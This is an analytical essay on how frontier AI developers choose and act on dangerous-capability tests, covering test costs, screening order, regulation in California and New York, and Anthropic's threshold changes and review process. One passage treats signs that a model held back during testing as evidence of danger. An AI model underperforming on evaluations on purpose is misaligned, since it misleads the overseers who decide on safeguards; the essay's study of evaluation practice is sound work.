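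Developers also choose their own tiers. In its governance framework, OpenAI counts a risk as severe if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Its Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI has widened the range of harms it counts without lowering the capability level at which it acts, since the upper two biological tiers in the governance framework repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical levels almost word for word.

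The Code sets lighter duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks the developer has already found acceptable. Roughly, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must know of no other difference that would make it riskier. The developer can then skip some of the work, including outside evaluation. This also affects repeat testing at OpenAI, which says it decides every six months whether to update the report on each of its most capable models. It doesn't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer.

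This exemption makes sense when the benchmarks can measure the difference between the models, because a full assessment of a slightly weaker model would probably give the same answer as before. But if both models score 98% on a saturated test, equal scores are poor evidence of equal ability. The exemption for a model due to be replaced is also questionable, because the old model may stay available after its replacement is released.

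### What California and New York leave to the developer

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they set and assess capability thresholds. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment, including the results and the role of outside evaluators. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

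The law doesn't set a capability threshold, prescribe a particular test, specify how sure a developer must be that a model is safe, or forbid the release of a model that scores badly. What a developer must do about an unclear result therefore depends on its own framework. This gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because precise commitments are easier to violate.

Anthropic and OpenAI both keep their legal compliance documents separate from their more ambitious policies. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a compliance framework, and OpenAI uses its governance framework for California and Europe while keeping the Preparedness Framework for practices that may go beyond the law. This makes the ambitious policies easier to change, but regulators may not be able to enforce them.

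New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and imposes similar duties, with a shorter limit of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a test result could have determined whether a release was legal. Amendments agreed with the governor removed that ban and brought the law much closer to California's. Under the amended law, a developer must disclose a bad result but can still release the model.

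### Required tests that would not change the developer's action

Rules can require a developer to run a test even when no result would change its plans. For example, a company that will keep its biological safeguards on whatever the result may still have to assess its next model's biological capabilities and publish the findings, even if that information has almost no value to the company.

The result can still be valuable to other people. A developer that counts only the tenth of the harm it bears itself has a break-even probability of 50%, so at a prior of 4% it would release the model without safeguards even after a flag. The same test could be worth 5.12 to society, but only if someone can make the developer act on the result. California's law does not let the state block a release because of a test result, so the benefit depends on whether customers, employees, journalists or legislators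 can apply enough pressure.

A developer that expects to release a model whatever the tests show may still reconsider if a result is far worse than it imagined, particularly if it has to publish that result. A series of comparable results can also show how fast abilities are growing, which helps in setting safety margins and preparing safeguards for the next threshold.

None of this justifies requiring every test for every model. Anthropic's experience with its three-month interval suggests that frequent mandatory testing can crowd out better testing. OpenAI avoids some of this problem by applying its framework only to releases that might plausibly reach a threshold whose risks its existing safeguards don't address. When a test's results matter only to outsiders, a simple test that stays the same across models may be more useful than an elaborate one that the developer redesigns each time.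 The developer's experts can then work on the results that could still change its own decision.

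## Dividing a limited evaluation budget

A developer usually has more candidate tests than it has time, money or specialists to run. Time is often the tightest of these. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some outside testers now get days with a model instead of weeks, and that they often share a single rate-limited connection with other testers. A developer can choose among the candidates as follows:

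1. Write down the available actions, their costs, and the current probability of danger for each risk.
2. List the candidate tests, with a rough price, duration and error rates for each. Include attacks on the safeguards and further elicitation work.
3. Strike out any test that could not change an action, either alone or together with another affordable test. Strike out any that would finish too late.
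4. For each remaining test or combination, estimate the value of information (the expected reduction in loss) per unit of cost, counting delay as a cost.
5. Run the best one and update the probability of danger.
6. Repeat, and stop when no affordable test or combination is worth its cost.

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) gives an exact version of this rule, written for AI agents that must decide whether to check a stored memory before acting on it. Adapted to the running example, the lowest expected loss at a probability of danger *p* with a remaining budget *B* is

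*V*(*p*, *B*) = min { *S*(*p*), min over tests *q* of [ *C*(*q*) + E *V*(*p*′, *B* − *C*(*q*)) ] }.

Here *S*(*p*) is the expected loss from stopping and taking the best action now, *C*(*q*) is the cost of test *q*, and *p*′ is the probability of danger once its result is known. E means the average over the possible results. The developer can use each test only once. The equation is easy to solve for two or three tests, but ten tests can be run in 3.6 million orders, so a developer would compare a few sensible plans.

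### A cheap screen before an expensive test

Take the running example again, at a prior of 4%. The deep test is the one from the earlier sections, with a sensitivity of 0.8, a specificity of 0.9 and a cost of 1. Suppose the developer also has an automated screen that costs only 0.1. It flags 95% of dangerous models but clears only 60% of harmless ones. If the two tests make independent errors, the main plans compare like this:

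| Plan | Expected loss after testing | Expected cost of tests | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen alone | 4.62 | 0.10 | 3.28 |
| Deep test alone | 2.88 | 1.00 | 4.12 |
| Both tests on every model | 2.61 | 1.10 | 4.29 |
| Deep test, then the screen on a flag | 2.61 | 1.01 | 4.38 |
| Screen, then the deep test on a flag | 2.61 | 0.52 | 4.87 |

Out of 1,000 such models, the screen flags 38 of the 40 dangerous ones and 384 of the 960 harmless ones. The developer runs the deep test on these 422 and releases the other 578 without safeguards. Running the deep test on those 578 would not change the decision to release them, because even if it flagged a model, the chance of danger would rise only to 2.7%, below the break-even probability of 5%.

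The last two plans use the same tests and lead to the same decisions, but the better one puts the cheap test first. This is why step 4 divides by cost. A developer that picked the test with the highest net value would start with the deep test and end up with 4.38.

If the screen flags a model and the deep test clears it, the model has a 2.2% chance of being dangerous. A second deep test with independent errors would then be worth 2.3, so the developer should run one if it is available at a cost of 1. If the developer can only repeat the first test with the same tools and assumptions, it should probably stop testing and release the model.

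### Why the screen should miss little

The screen in this example wrongly flags about 40% of harmless models, but each false alarm adds an expected loss of only 2, which is 1 for the deep test plus a 10% chance of losing 10 to unnecessary safeguards. If the screen misses a dangerous model, nobody examines that model again and the expected harm is 200. The expected loss would have been 49 if the screen had flagged it, so the miss adds 151.

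The gap narrows because there are 24 harmless models for every dangerous one, but one percentage point of sensitivity is still worth about three points of specificity. A screen with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.85 has the same combined total as before, but running the deep test only on the models it flags gives a net value of 3.84, which is worse than skipping the screen.

The right order also depends on the prior. At a prior of 30%, where the deep test alone is worth nothing, the screen is worth 1.35, because it misses so few dangerous models that a clear result lowers the chance of danger to 3.4%. The developer should run the deep test only if the screen *clears* the model, since after a flag it should choose safeguards whatever the deep test finds. This plan has a net value of 2.68.

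### What a shared blind spot does

Now suppose that a fifth of dangerous models show their ability only with more computing time than either test allows, so both tests miss them. At a prior of 4%, the net value of screening first falls from 4.87 to 3.72, and the net value of the deep test alone falls to 2.90. Screening first is still better by about the same amount as before. Better elicitation that removed this blind spot would be worth 1.15, so the developer should spend up to that much on it.

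If the prior chance of danger is 30%, the same blind spot makes neither test worth running. The chance of danger would still be 14% after two clear results, so the developer should add safeguards whatever the tests show. A shared blind spot reduces the value of testing much more when the developer relies on clear results to leave safeguards out than when it relies on flags to add them.

Screening first also helps less when both tests flag many of the same harmless models, as they will if models can score well on both with textbook knowledge that is no use in a laboratory. In the extreme case, where the screen flags every harmless model that the deep test would flag, the advantage of screening first falls from 0.75 to 0.17 at a prior of 4%.

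### Automated tests and deep dives

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a sequence of three assessments. The first compares the new model's benchmark scores with those of models that developers have already judged safe enough. If that doesn't settle the question, a "bottleneck" assessment tests for skills that experts think would-be attackers lack, such as laboratory technique. If no bottleneck remains, the developer can simulate a large part of the attack, for example in an uplift study. The Forum notes that developers often run these assessments in parallel or go back and forth between them.

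OpenAI has only two stages of testing, automated tests and then sometimes a deep dive to check that the automated tests measure the right things. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it needs tests that can keep up.

A deep dive on a model flagged by OpenAI's automated tests can reveal a false alarm. To find dangerous models that the tests missed, OpenAI would have to run deep dives on some models the tests had cleared. Its framework allows this but doesn't require it, and the Safety Advisory Group may recommend no further action when no automated test reaches its preset score.

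The Forum's guidance fits the arithmetic above better. The Forum says developers may err on the side of sending too many models for further assessment, because missing a harmful capability is worse than doing extra tests. OpenAI wants its evaluations to have both high precision (most flagged models are dangerous) and high recall (few dangerous models are missed). Precision matters much less for a first screen. The screen in the example is worth using even though only 9% of the models it flags are dangerous.

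The two approaches also differ in how far a developer can shorten the screen. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, kept only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had solved. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, and the rest still ranked agents in nearly the same order. Predictions of absolute scores were much less reliable, especially for agents with unfamiliar scaffolds. A shortened test may therefore be good enough to show that a new model is weaker than one already released, which is the Forum's first step. But it is a poor way to check whether a model has reached a fixed score, which is the purpose of OpenAI's automated tests.

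### What tests cost and how long they take

Most published prices are for automated benchmarks. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) and *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimate the cost of several, and Axios and the Frontier Model Forum give some figures for harder tests.

| Test | Cost | Duration | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, a hacking benchmark | $1.57 to $197, depending on the model | no figure | *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* |
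| RE-Bench, AI research tasks | $140 to $840 | up to 8 hours per task | *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* |
| PaperBench, replicating AI papers | about $9,500 | 12 hours per paper | *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* |
| One unpublished software flaw for a harder hacking test | $50,000 to $100,000 | no figure | Axios |
| Bottleneck assessment near a threshold | no figure | a few days to two weeks | Frontier Model Forum |

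The benchmark prices cover one pass and leave out staff time. Running everything eight times to measure reliability would multiply those prices by eight. A long attempt that used 50 million tokens would cost at least $750 before discounts at Claude Opus 4.1's list price of $15 per million input tokens.

Evaluations can still be expensive even though prices for AI models have fallen. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the average cost of running SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, had stayed roughly constant, and that running it on some models cost thousands of dollars. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that running one frontier model through a related benchmark once cost more than $2,200.

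Comparable prices are missing for expert red-teaming and laboratory trials, the tests where a developer most needs to know whether the result is worth the cost. Participant hours give some idea of the scale. If all 153 novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues had attended every session, they would have spent about 23,900 hours in the laboratory, not counting staff time.

A smaller trial is cheaper but may be inconclusive. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a laboratory study by Anthropic with eight participants. If researchers split eight people evenly into groups with and without the model, the result is statistically significant only if everyone with the model succeeds and nobody without it does. A small study can still be useful as a first stage. Several experts interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting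 standard, advised piloting the tasks before recruiting many participants, because a pilot can reveal badly designed tasks early.

Delay can also cancel the benefit of screening first. If each week of delay counts as a loss of 0.5, as before, that benefit disappears once the screen holds up the release by a week and a half. The Forum says automated comparisons take days, so this is usually not a problem. But if checking and reporting take two weeks, the developer should start both tests at the same time.

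### How testing investment affects detection

A developer also has to divide its budget between tests for the current model and tests for later, more dangerous models. Bova and colleagues simulated this choice in their 2024 model. Their danger scale runs from 0 to 10, with a threshold at 5. As before, the chance of missing a model past the threshold is e^(−*A*), where *A* is the detection rate added up from the threshold to the model's danger level.

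Suppose the rate is 0.5 at every level. By the time models reach the top of the scale, *A* is 2.5 and there is an 8% chance that the tests have missed the crossing. If the evaluators run out of money to build tests for levels above 6 and the rate there falls to 0.1, *A* drops to 0.9 and the chance of a miss rises to 41%. Raising the rate to 2 up to level 6 would reduce that chance to 9%, even with the rate above level 6 still at 0.1. Good tests just past the threshold can therefore make up for weak ones at higher levels, but if the threshold lies well inside the poorly tested range, the chance of a miss exceeds 80%.

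Bova and colleagues also simulated how competition might affect spending on tests. In the simulation, developers pay for good tests at first, then cut back under market pressure. The early tests keep working for a while, so estimates of danger look accurate until models become too advanced for the tests, and then the errors grow quickly. A good record of past estimates could therefore persuade people that the danger is well understood just as the tests are about to fail.

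Bova and colleagues recommend dividing each period's budget between testing for dangers close to the current frontier and testing around a distant threshold. If evaluators test only near the frontier, their estimates fall further behind over time, while testing only around the threshold keeps them from seeing models approach it, so they may prepare too late. Bova and colleagues add that the longer evaluators wait to build good tests, the more they must spend in a shorter time for even a moderate chance of detecting danger.

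The numbers are illustrative. In the model, the same resources produce roughly the same detection rate at any level of danger, but the price of unpublished software flaws suggests that harder tests can cost far more. The model also has no false alarms, so it can't show when to stop testing. Bova and colleagues considered applying it to real evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, another evaluation group, but concluded that its assumptions were unlikely to hold in practice.

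The procedure above counts only the next release, so it undervalues tests that a developer can reuse. At a prior of 4%, a hard test that costs 4 to build and is as accurate as the deep test would have a net value of only about 1 if used for one release. If the developer used it for four similar releases, it would cost 1 per release and have a net value of about 4 per release.

### More tasks or better elicitation

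*More compute, more capability*, from the AI Security Institute, shows how much a limit on computing can lower a model's measured capability. The institute measured the length of hacking tasks that models could complete 80% of the time. For the leading models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased this length from about 2 hours to about 14. In one simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens.

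Raising the token limit per task reduces the number of tasks that fit in the budget. A budget of 500 million tokens covers 200 tasks at 2.5 million each, or ten at 50 million. With ten tasks, the standard error can be as large as 16 percentage points. A sensible compromise is to run every task at the low limit, then rerun only the failures with more computing until the score stops rising. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" on this principle. Extra computing doesn't raise scores on every benchmark. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget.

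A developer can also save money by stopping a test early. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from the same institute that stops sampling once the estimate is precise enough. In nine trial settings, it cut 57% to 97% of the planned runs and changed the scores very little. It stops more conservatively when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, because a rare success at a dangerous task may matter a lot.

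For a release decision, precision is only a rough guide to when to stop testing. Suppose the limit is 60% and a model scores 20%. Estimating that score to within 2.5 points, the precision used in Pilditch's trials, would take around 1,200 independent tasks. After 50 tasks, the score is already seven standard errors below the limit, so random error almost certainly won't change the decision. The developer should spend the rest of the budget checking whether weak elicitation explains the low score.

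### The model or its safeguards, and one risk or several

Suppose the safeguards are equally likely to be strong, leaving a harm of 20, or weak, leaving a harm of 100, and withholding the model means a loss of 60. A red team could test the safeguards as accurately as the deep test assesses the model, flagging 80% of weak safeguards and clearing 90% of strong ones. At a 70% chance that the model is dangerous, the red team's result is worth 6.2 and the deep test's is worth 4.1. At a 4% chance, the red team's result is worth nothing and the deep test's is worth 3.2.

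These figures understate the value of safeguard tests because the results can be reused. OpenAI expects most releases to need few new safeguards or stress tests, so one thorough attack on the existing safeguards can inform several release decisions.

With several risks, an equal split can waste most of the budget. Suppose a developer puts the chance of danger at 0.4% for one risk, 4% for another and 30% for a third, with the same costs and kinds of test for each. Running the deep test once for each risk would cost 3 and have a net value of 2.12, all of it from the second risk. The developer would do much better to choose a plan for each:

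| Chance of danger | Best plan | Expected cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | No test | 0 | 0 |
| 4% | Screen, then the deep test on a flag | 0.52 | 4.87 |
| 30% | Screen, then the deep test on a clear result | 0.54 | 2.68 |

The total net value is about 7.5, for about a third of the money. This assumes the developer's priors are right. A risk estimated at 0.4% gets no tests, so if that estimate is too low, nothing in the plan will correct it. An occasional inexpensive check on neglected risks is therefore probably worthwhile.

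### Every model or every few months

The most realistic simulations take too many resources to repeat for every release, so the Frontier Model Forum suggests running them periodically to assess the general level of risk and applying the results to representative models. Automated tests require few enough resources to run on every model, and a developer can decide in advance how large a jump in scores, or how long a gap since the last fuller assessment, will trigger another one.

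A developer that tests each named model only once could miss improvements between checkpoints (saved versions) of the same model. AISI had already tested one checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview when it found that a later one could complete a simulated attack called "Cooling Tower", succeeding in three of ten attempts. No model had completed the attack before.

Alarming results from periodic trials also stay useful for longer than reassuring ones. If novices can get dangerous help from one model, they can probably get it from a more capable successor, so an alarming result can justify safeguards for several releases. A reassuring result is weak evidence about a successor that is much more capable. A developer therefore needs to repeat a trial much sooner if it is using the result to justify leaving safeguards out than if it is using it to justify keeping them.

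## Fixing in advance what each result will lead to

The calculations so far assume that the developer acts on what it learns. In the running example, the deep test is worth 5.12 at a 4% prior because a flag leads to safeguards. If the developer added safeguards after half of the flags, the test would be worth 2.56. If it acted on fewer than one flag in five, the test would be worth less than its cost of 1.

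A developer can strengthen the link between test results and its decisions by writing down, before testing starts, what it will do after each possible result, who will do it and by when.

### The result-to-action table

Suppose the developer puts the chance of danger at 4% for biology and 30% for hacking, with the same costs and tests as before. Adding safeguards takes two weeks.

| Test | If it flags the model | If it clears the model | If the result is unclear | Who acts | Result due |
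|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology screen | Run the deep test | Release as is | Run the deep test | Head of testing | 4 weeks before launch |
| Biology deep test, after the screen flags the model | Add safeguards | Release as is | Add safeguards | Head of safeguards | 2 weeks before launch |
| Hacking deep test, alone | Add safeguards | Add safeguards | Add safeguards | Head of safeguards | 2 weeks before launch |

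The column for unclear results is the easiest to leave out, but leaving it empty lets anyone who wants to launch treat an unclear result as a pass. In the second row, the screen has already raised the chance of danger to 9%. An unclear deep test leaves it at 9%, above the break-even probability of 5%, so the developer should add safeguards. If the screen had also been unclear, the chance would still be 4%, below break-even, and plain release would be the better choice.

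The developer also has to say which results count as unclear. A test that runs out of time probably provides no information about the model. But signs that the model held back are evidence of danger if a dangerous model is more likely to hold back than a harmless one. If the prior probability that the model is dangerous is 4%, even weak evidence of this kind would justify safeguards.

The last row has the same action in every column, so that test can't affect this decision. Before crossing it out, the developer should consider it in combination with other tests, since it would belong in the table if a hacking screen had first cleared the model.

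Each test result is due by the launch date minus the time needed to carry out the action it could lead to. If safeguards take more than a week to add, a result that arrives a week before launch can lead to them only if someone postpones the launch. The table should name the person who can do that.

In 2024, however, Anthropic stopped relying on prespecified tests because they might miss new risks or be too cautious, and because its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. These problems are a good reason to let testers revise the table until the results come in, with a dated record of each change, but a weaker reason to have no table, since the available actions change more slowly than the tests do.

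### How the link breaks

Sometimes the tests finish after the decision. The 2024 post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* points out that testing before deployment causes delay, which gives companies a reason to rush. A company can avoid both the delay and the rush by using the model before testing is finished, but then the results come too late for the decision to use it. Anthropic did something similar with Model 2, an internal model somewhat more capable than its Mythos 5. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Model 2 had not been through the full set of predeployment tests. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the review before internal use was much shorter than usual and consisted mostly of discussions among key staff, with evidence mainly from older checkpoints. Anthropic did begin with a limited deployment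 in places with better controls. But if the danger comes from internal use, the due dates for tests should count back from the first internal use, not the public launch.

A developer can also decide on the right action and fail to carry it out everywhere. Anthropic began deploying models with filters against biological weapons requests in May 2025, but until April 2026 the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rated and chatted with its models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access to the models without the filters and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the filters and the logging, so no one noticed the gap. Anthropic's later review found no clearly concerning misuse. A table should therefore also name someone to check that the action was taken, preferably someone other than the person responsible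 for taking it.

Who reads the results also matters. Suppose a launch manager weighs the cost of safeguards six times as heavily as the company should, because a delay would count against them personally. Their break-even probability is 60/200, or 30%. A flag from the deep test raises a 4% prior to only 25%, so they would release the model without safeguards even if they read the evidence correctly. Companies have the same problem. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic is leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

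Finally, some reports don't make clear what result would have counted as dangerous. Anthropic publishes a system card with each major release, and the one for Claude Opus 4.8 listed scores that Anthropic considered "notable". On two long virology tasks the threshold was 0.80, and the model scored 0.77 and 0.89. On a virology quiz the threshold was the experts' average of 0.221, and the model scored 0.47. Passing these thresholds led to no new action, which is reasonable because Anthropic already had strong safeguards for this risk. But a reader can't tell from the word "notable" whether any score would have led to new action.

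Words such as "threshold" and "low" raise similar doubts. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* complains that the evaluation report for Claude 3 Opus wrongly described a real threshold as a "yellow line". A reply from Anthropic's side called this a difference in terminology. Mowshowitz notes that "very low", "low" and "medium" risk have no strict definitions. He also asked Anthropic to say when a certain safeguard would be required, since it had written that it would invest in the safeguard "if required".

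### Anthropic's rewritten novel-weapons threshold

A developer can also change the threshold itself. In version 3.3 of its policy, dated 26 May 2026, Anthropic changed its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

| | Old threshold (version 3.1) | New threshold (version 3.3) |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Significantly help | Substitute for the scarce human expertise that is the main barrier |
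| Whom it helps | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
| How much of the work | Creating or obtaining weapons and deploying them | The whole job from design to dissemination, which would otherwise take one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists |
| Scale of harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

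Anthropic wrote in its log of policy updates that it had revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". In the Opus 4.8 system card, it called the change a clarification of what it had always meant, and said its past arguments that a model had not crossed the old threshold would also show that the model had not crossed the new one.

That argument shows only that a model below the old threshold is also below the new one, which follows if the new one is harder to reach. The worry is about a model that is below the new threshold but above the old one. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* notes that failing to reach the new threshold doesn't show whether Opus 4.8 reached the old one.

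In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz objects to calling the change a clarification. He considers the new threshold strictly harder to cross, so he regards the change as a weakening of the policy. He also doubts the reasoning behind it, because lacking a top virologist is only one of many barriers to making a new weapon that together protect the public. A model that lowered the other barriers would no longer meet the threshold. He thinks a well-funded state programme might succeed with second-tier virologists, and that a model could be dangerous without enabling the whole process. He can see why someone might favour the new wording, but thinks it sets the threshold too high.

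Mowshowitz is right that the new threshold is harder to cross for the worst weapons. But "strictly harder" is not quite right, because the new wording also covers weapons on the scale of COVID-19, while the old wording required something far worse. A model that could replace a top specialist, but only for a weapon of that scale, might cross the new threshold without crossing the old one.

According to The Next Web, Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that its models may give significant uplift to relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. "Significant uplift" is very close to the wording of the old threshold. This makes it plausible that a model had crossed the old threshold, but doesn't prove it, because that threshold also specified the scale of harm.

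Crossing the threshold would have committed Anthropic to extending its safeguards to more kinds of request. The change may have had little practical effect, since Mowshowitz describes the biological filters that accompanied Mythos 5 as draconian. He expects AI companies to take their rules seriously but not literally, finding a way round a threshold that a harmless model has technically crossed and acting cautiously with a risky model that hasn't crossed it. He would still like companies to honour thresholds that seem not to matter, because people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons to disregard them. He accepts that a company must sometimes loosen a rule, since otherwise nobody would dare write a strict one, but he wants much stronger grounds for doing so when a model is about to trigger it.

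A company that changes a threshold can avoid this suspicion with fairly little extra work by assessing the next model under both versions and publishing both results. Mowshowitz asked for roughly this with Opus 4.8, though he believed the model had not crossed the old threshold. Anthropic has also reworded its threshold for automated AI research, and the same practice would help there.

### Who approves decisions at Anthropic

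Under Anthropic's current policy, the company's experts draft each risk report and collect internal criticism. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models. They approve the report before telling the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of independent trustees that helps choose the company's directors. The board and the Trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers pose similar risks.

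Anthropic must get an outside review when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out so much that a reader couldn't judge the conclusions. The chief executive, the officer, the board or the Trust can each decide that the public version leaves out that much. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request a review for any reason. It did not request one for the August report, but Mowshowitz thinks it should next time.

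The Trust approves the choice of reviewers, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic and who publish their findings. They receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the officer have made their decision. A review can lead them to reverse it or to decide differently next time, so it is most useful for models that the company can still withdraw. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report.

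At least 200 employees also see the unredacted report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. These are real checks, but none of those employees can stop a release.

The named decision-maker may not understand the evidence. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that decision-makers sign a statement of what they understand, what they don't, and whether the gaps matter. Others would then test whether the decision-makers can explain the safety argument, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company, but they have not yet checked whether the tests measure understanding. Even so, it takes a few minutes to ask the person named in the table which result would change their mind.

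### Letting others act on the results

In an essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei proposes giving some of these decisions to people outside the company (summarized in Parekh 2026, *AI*). Government agencies, or testers they license, would test frontier models for biological, hacking, loss-of-control and national security risks. The government could block a release or even an internal training run, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Evaluators would work inside the companies, much as bank examiners do, with access like an employee's. A qualified agency would hold back models that reached a capability threshold without safety and security to match. Amodei says Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators. He still rejects a general pause.

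Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, had already objected to this approach in September. He argued that product liability should discipline AI companies and that they should not need government approval for their models, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he called fears about AI a "panic". In October he conceded that parts of a bill written by Anthropic could be reasonable for true frontier companies. But he warned, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), that its computing-power threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

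Liability can work well for harms that a company can pay for. Suppose safeguards would avert a 10% chance of a harm of 2,000, and the company has assets of 2,000. If it expects to pay in full, its expected loss is the full expected harm of 200, and its break-even probability is 5%, as it should be. Now suppose the safeguards would avert a 1% chance of a harm of 20,000. The expected harm is the same, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is only 20 and its break-even probability rises to 50%. Liability is therefore weakest for the catastrophes that these tests are about. Amodei wants to keep it alongside regulation, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability alone isn't enough.

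Sacks's worry about approval is also partly justified. If an agency blocked every model that the deep test flagged, at a loss of 60 each time, the expected loss at a 4% prior would be 9.28, which is worse than the loss of 8 with no test. If the agency required safeguards instead, the expected loss would be 2.88. Amodei's version allows this, since a developer could satisfy the agency by improving its safeguards, but a law that allowed only approval or refusal would not.

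### Counting value beyond one release

It may be too narrow to judge a test by its effect on one release. A result can also improve safeguards, warn rivals, settle later decisions or help governments write rules. Anthropic skipped expert red-teaming and uplift trials for Opus 4.8 because it could rely on earlier findings about the stronger Mythos Preview, so those earlier tests informed at least two releases. The reuse had limits, because Opus 4.8 beat Mythos Preview on parts of two biological tests (*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*). Mowshowitz accepts Anthropic's conclusion but regrets the skipped tests, because he thinks companies should stay in practice.

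This objection is correct, and the value it describes can be large. The hacking test from the table, for example, can't change the developer's own decision. But suppose a rival has a very similar model and will add safeguards only if the chance of danger is above 50%. If the rival was certain to respond to a published flag, the test would be worth 44.9 to society, the same as for a developer that waits for proof. Even with a 5% chance of a response, the test would be worth 2.2, which is more than its cost.

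But the 5% is a guess, and a similar guess could justify almost any test. If the chance is 1%, the value is 0.45 and the test isn't worth running. So a developer that wants to count outside value should give each outside use its own row in the table, with a named user, the decision that user faces, the result that would change that decision and the date by which the user needs the result. Where possible, the developer should ask the users for these details. A row with only "informs policymakers" in it should be given no value until someone can say which policymakers and what they would do.

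The developer should also compare the test with cheaper ways of informing the same people. In this example, a flag from the automated screen would move the rival just past 50%, at a tenth of the price. The developer should then count only what the deep test adds to that, such as a result that is harder for the rival to dismiss.

Afterwards, someone should check whether the people named acted. The Next Web reports that Anthropic discloses its safeguard failures partly to prompt other developers to look for the same gaps, and that no rival has published anything comparable. Rivals may have checked privately, so this doesn't show that the disclosures failed. But if a developer keeps counting on others to respond and never sees them do so, it should treat a response as less likely, and some of its tests will then no longer be worth running.

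## Biological weapons tests and the decision to add safeguards

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against biological misuse than it had used on any earlier model. Its tests had not shown that the model was dangerous, but according to Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company could not rule out that Opus 4 gave enough help with weapons to need level 3 of its AI Safety Levels. The level 3 safeguards include classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers in real time, and stronger protection of the model's weights. Anthropic kept a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, at level 2.

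### A result just under the limit

Anthropic had tested both models in an uplift study. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group could use the internet but not Claude, and the others had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Anthropic gives the results in its risk report of February 2026:

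| Group | Average score | Ratio to control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic's limit was a score 2.8 times the control group's. The group using Opus 4 stayed under it, and everyone in that group still made critical errors. But the control group averaged 25%, which put the limit at 70%, well within the error on the Opus 4 group's 63%. The control group's average matters just as much. If it had been 22.5%, the same 63% would have reached the limit exactly.

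Anthropic doesn't explain what the ± in its table means. If 13 points is a standard error, the chance that the true score was above 70% is roughly 30%. If it is half the width of a 95% interval, the chance is about 15%. (Both figures use the normal curve and ignore error in the control group.) For Sonnet 4, the chance is under 1% either way. With the running example's 5% break-even probability, a developer should add safeguards to Opus 4 but not to Sonnet 4, which is what Anthropic did.

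This calculation assumes that a model becomes dangerous at a ratio of 2.8, which nobody has shown. But other evidence supported the same conclusion. Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience spent three days questioning the models. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, though it still made errors that would stop many attackers. Sonnet 4 was about as helpful as its predecessor. The tests were worth running because they separated two models that Anthropic went on to treat differently.

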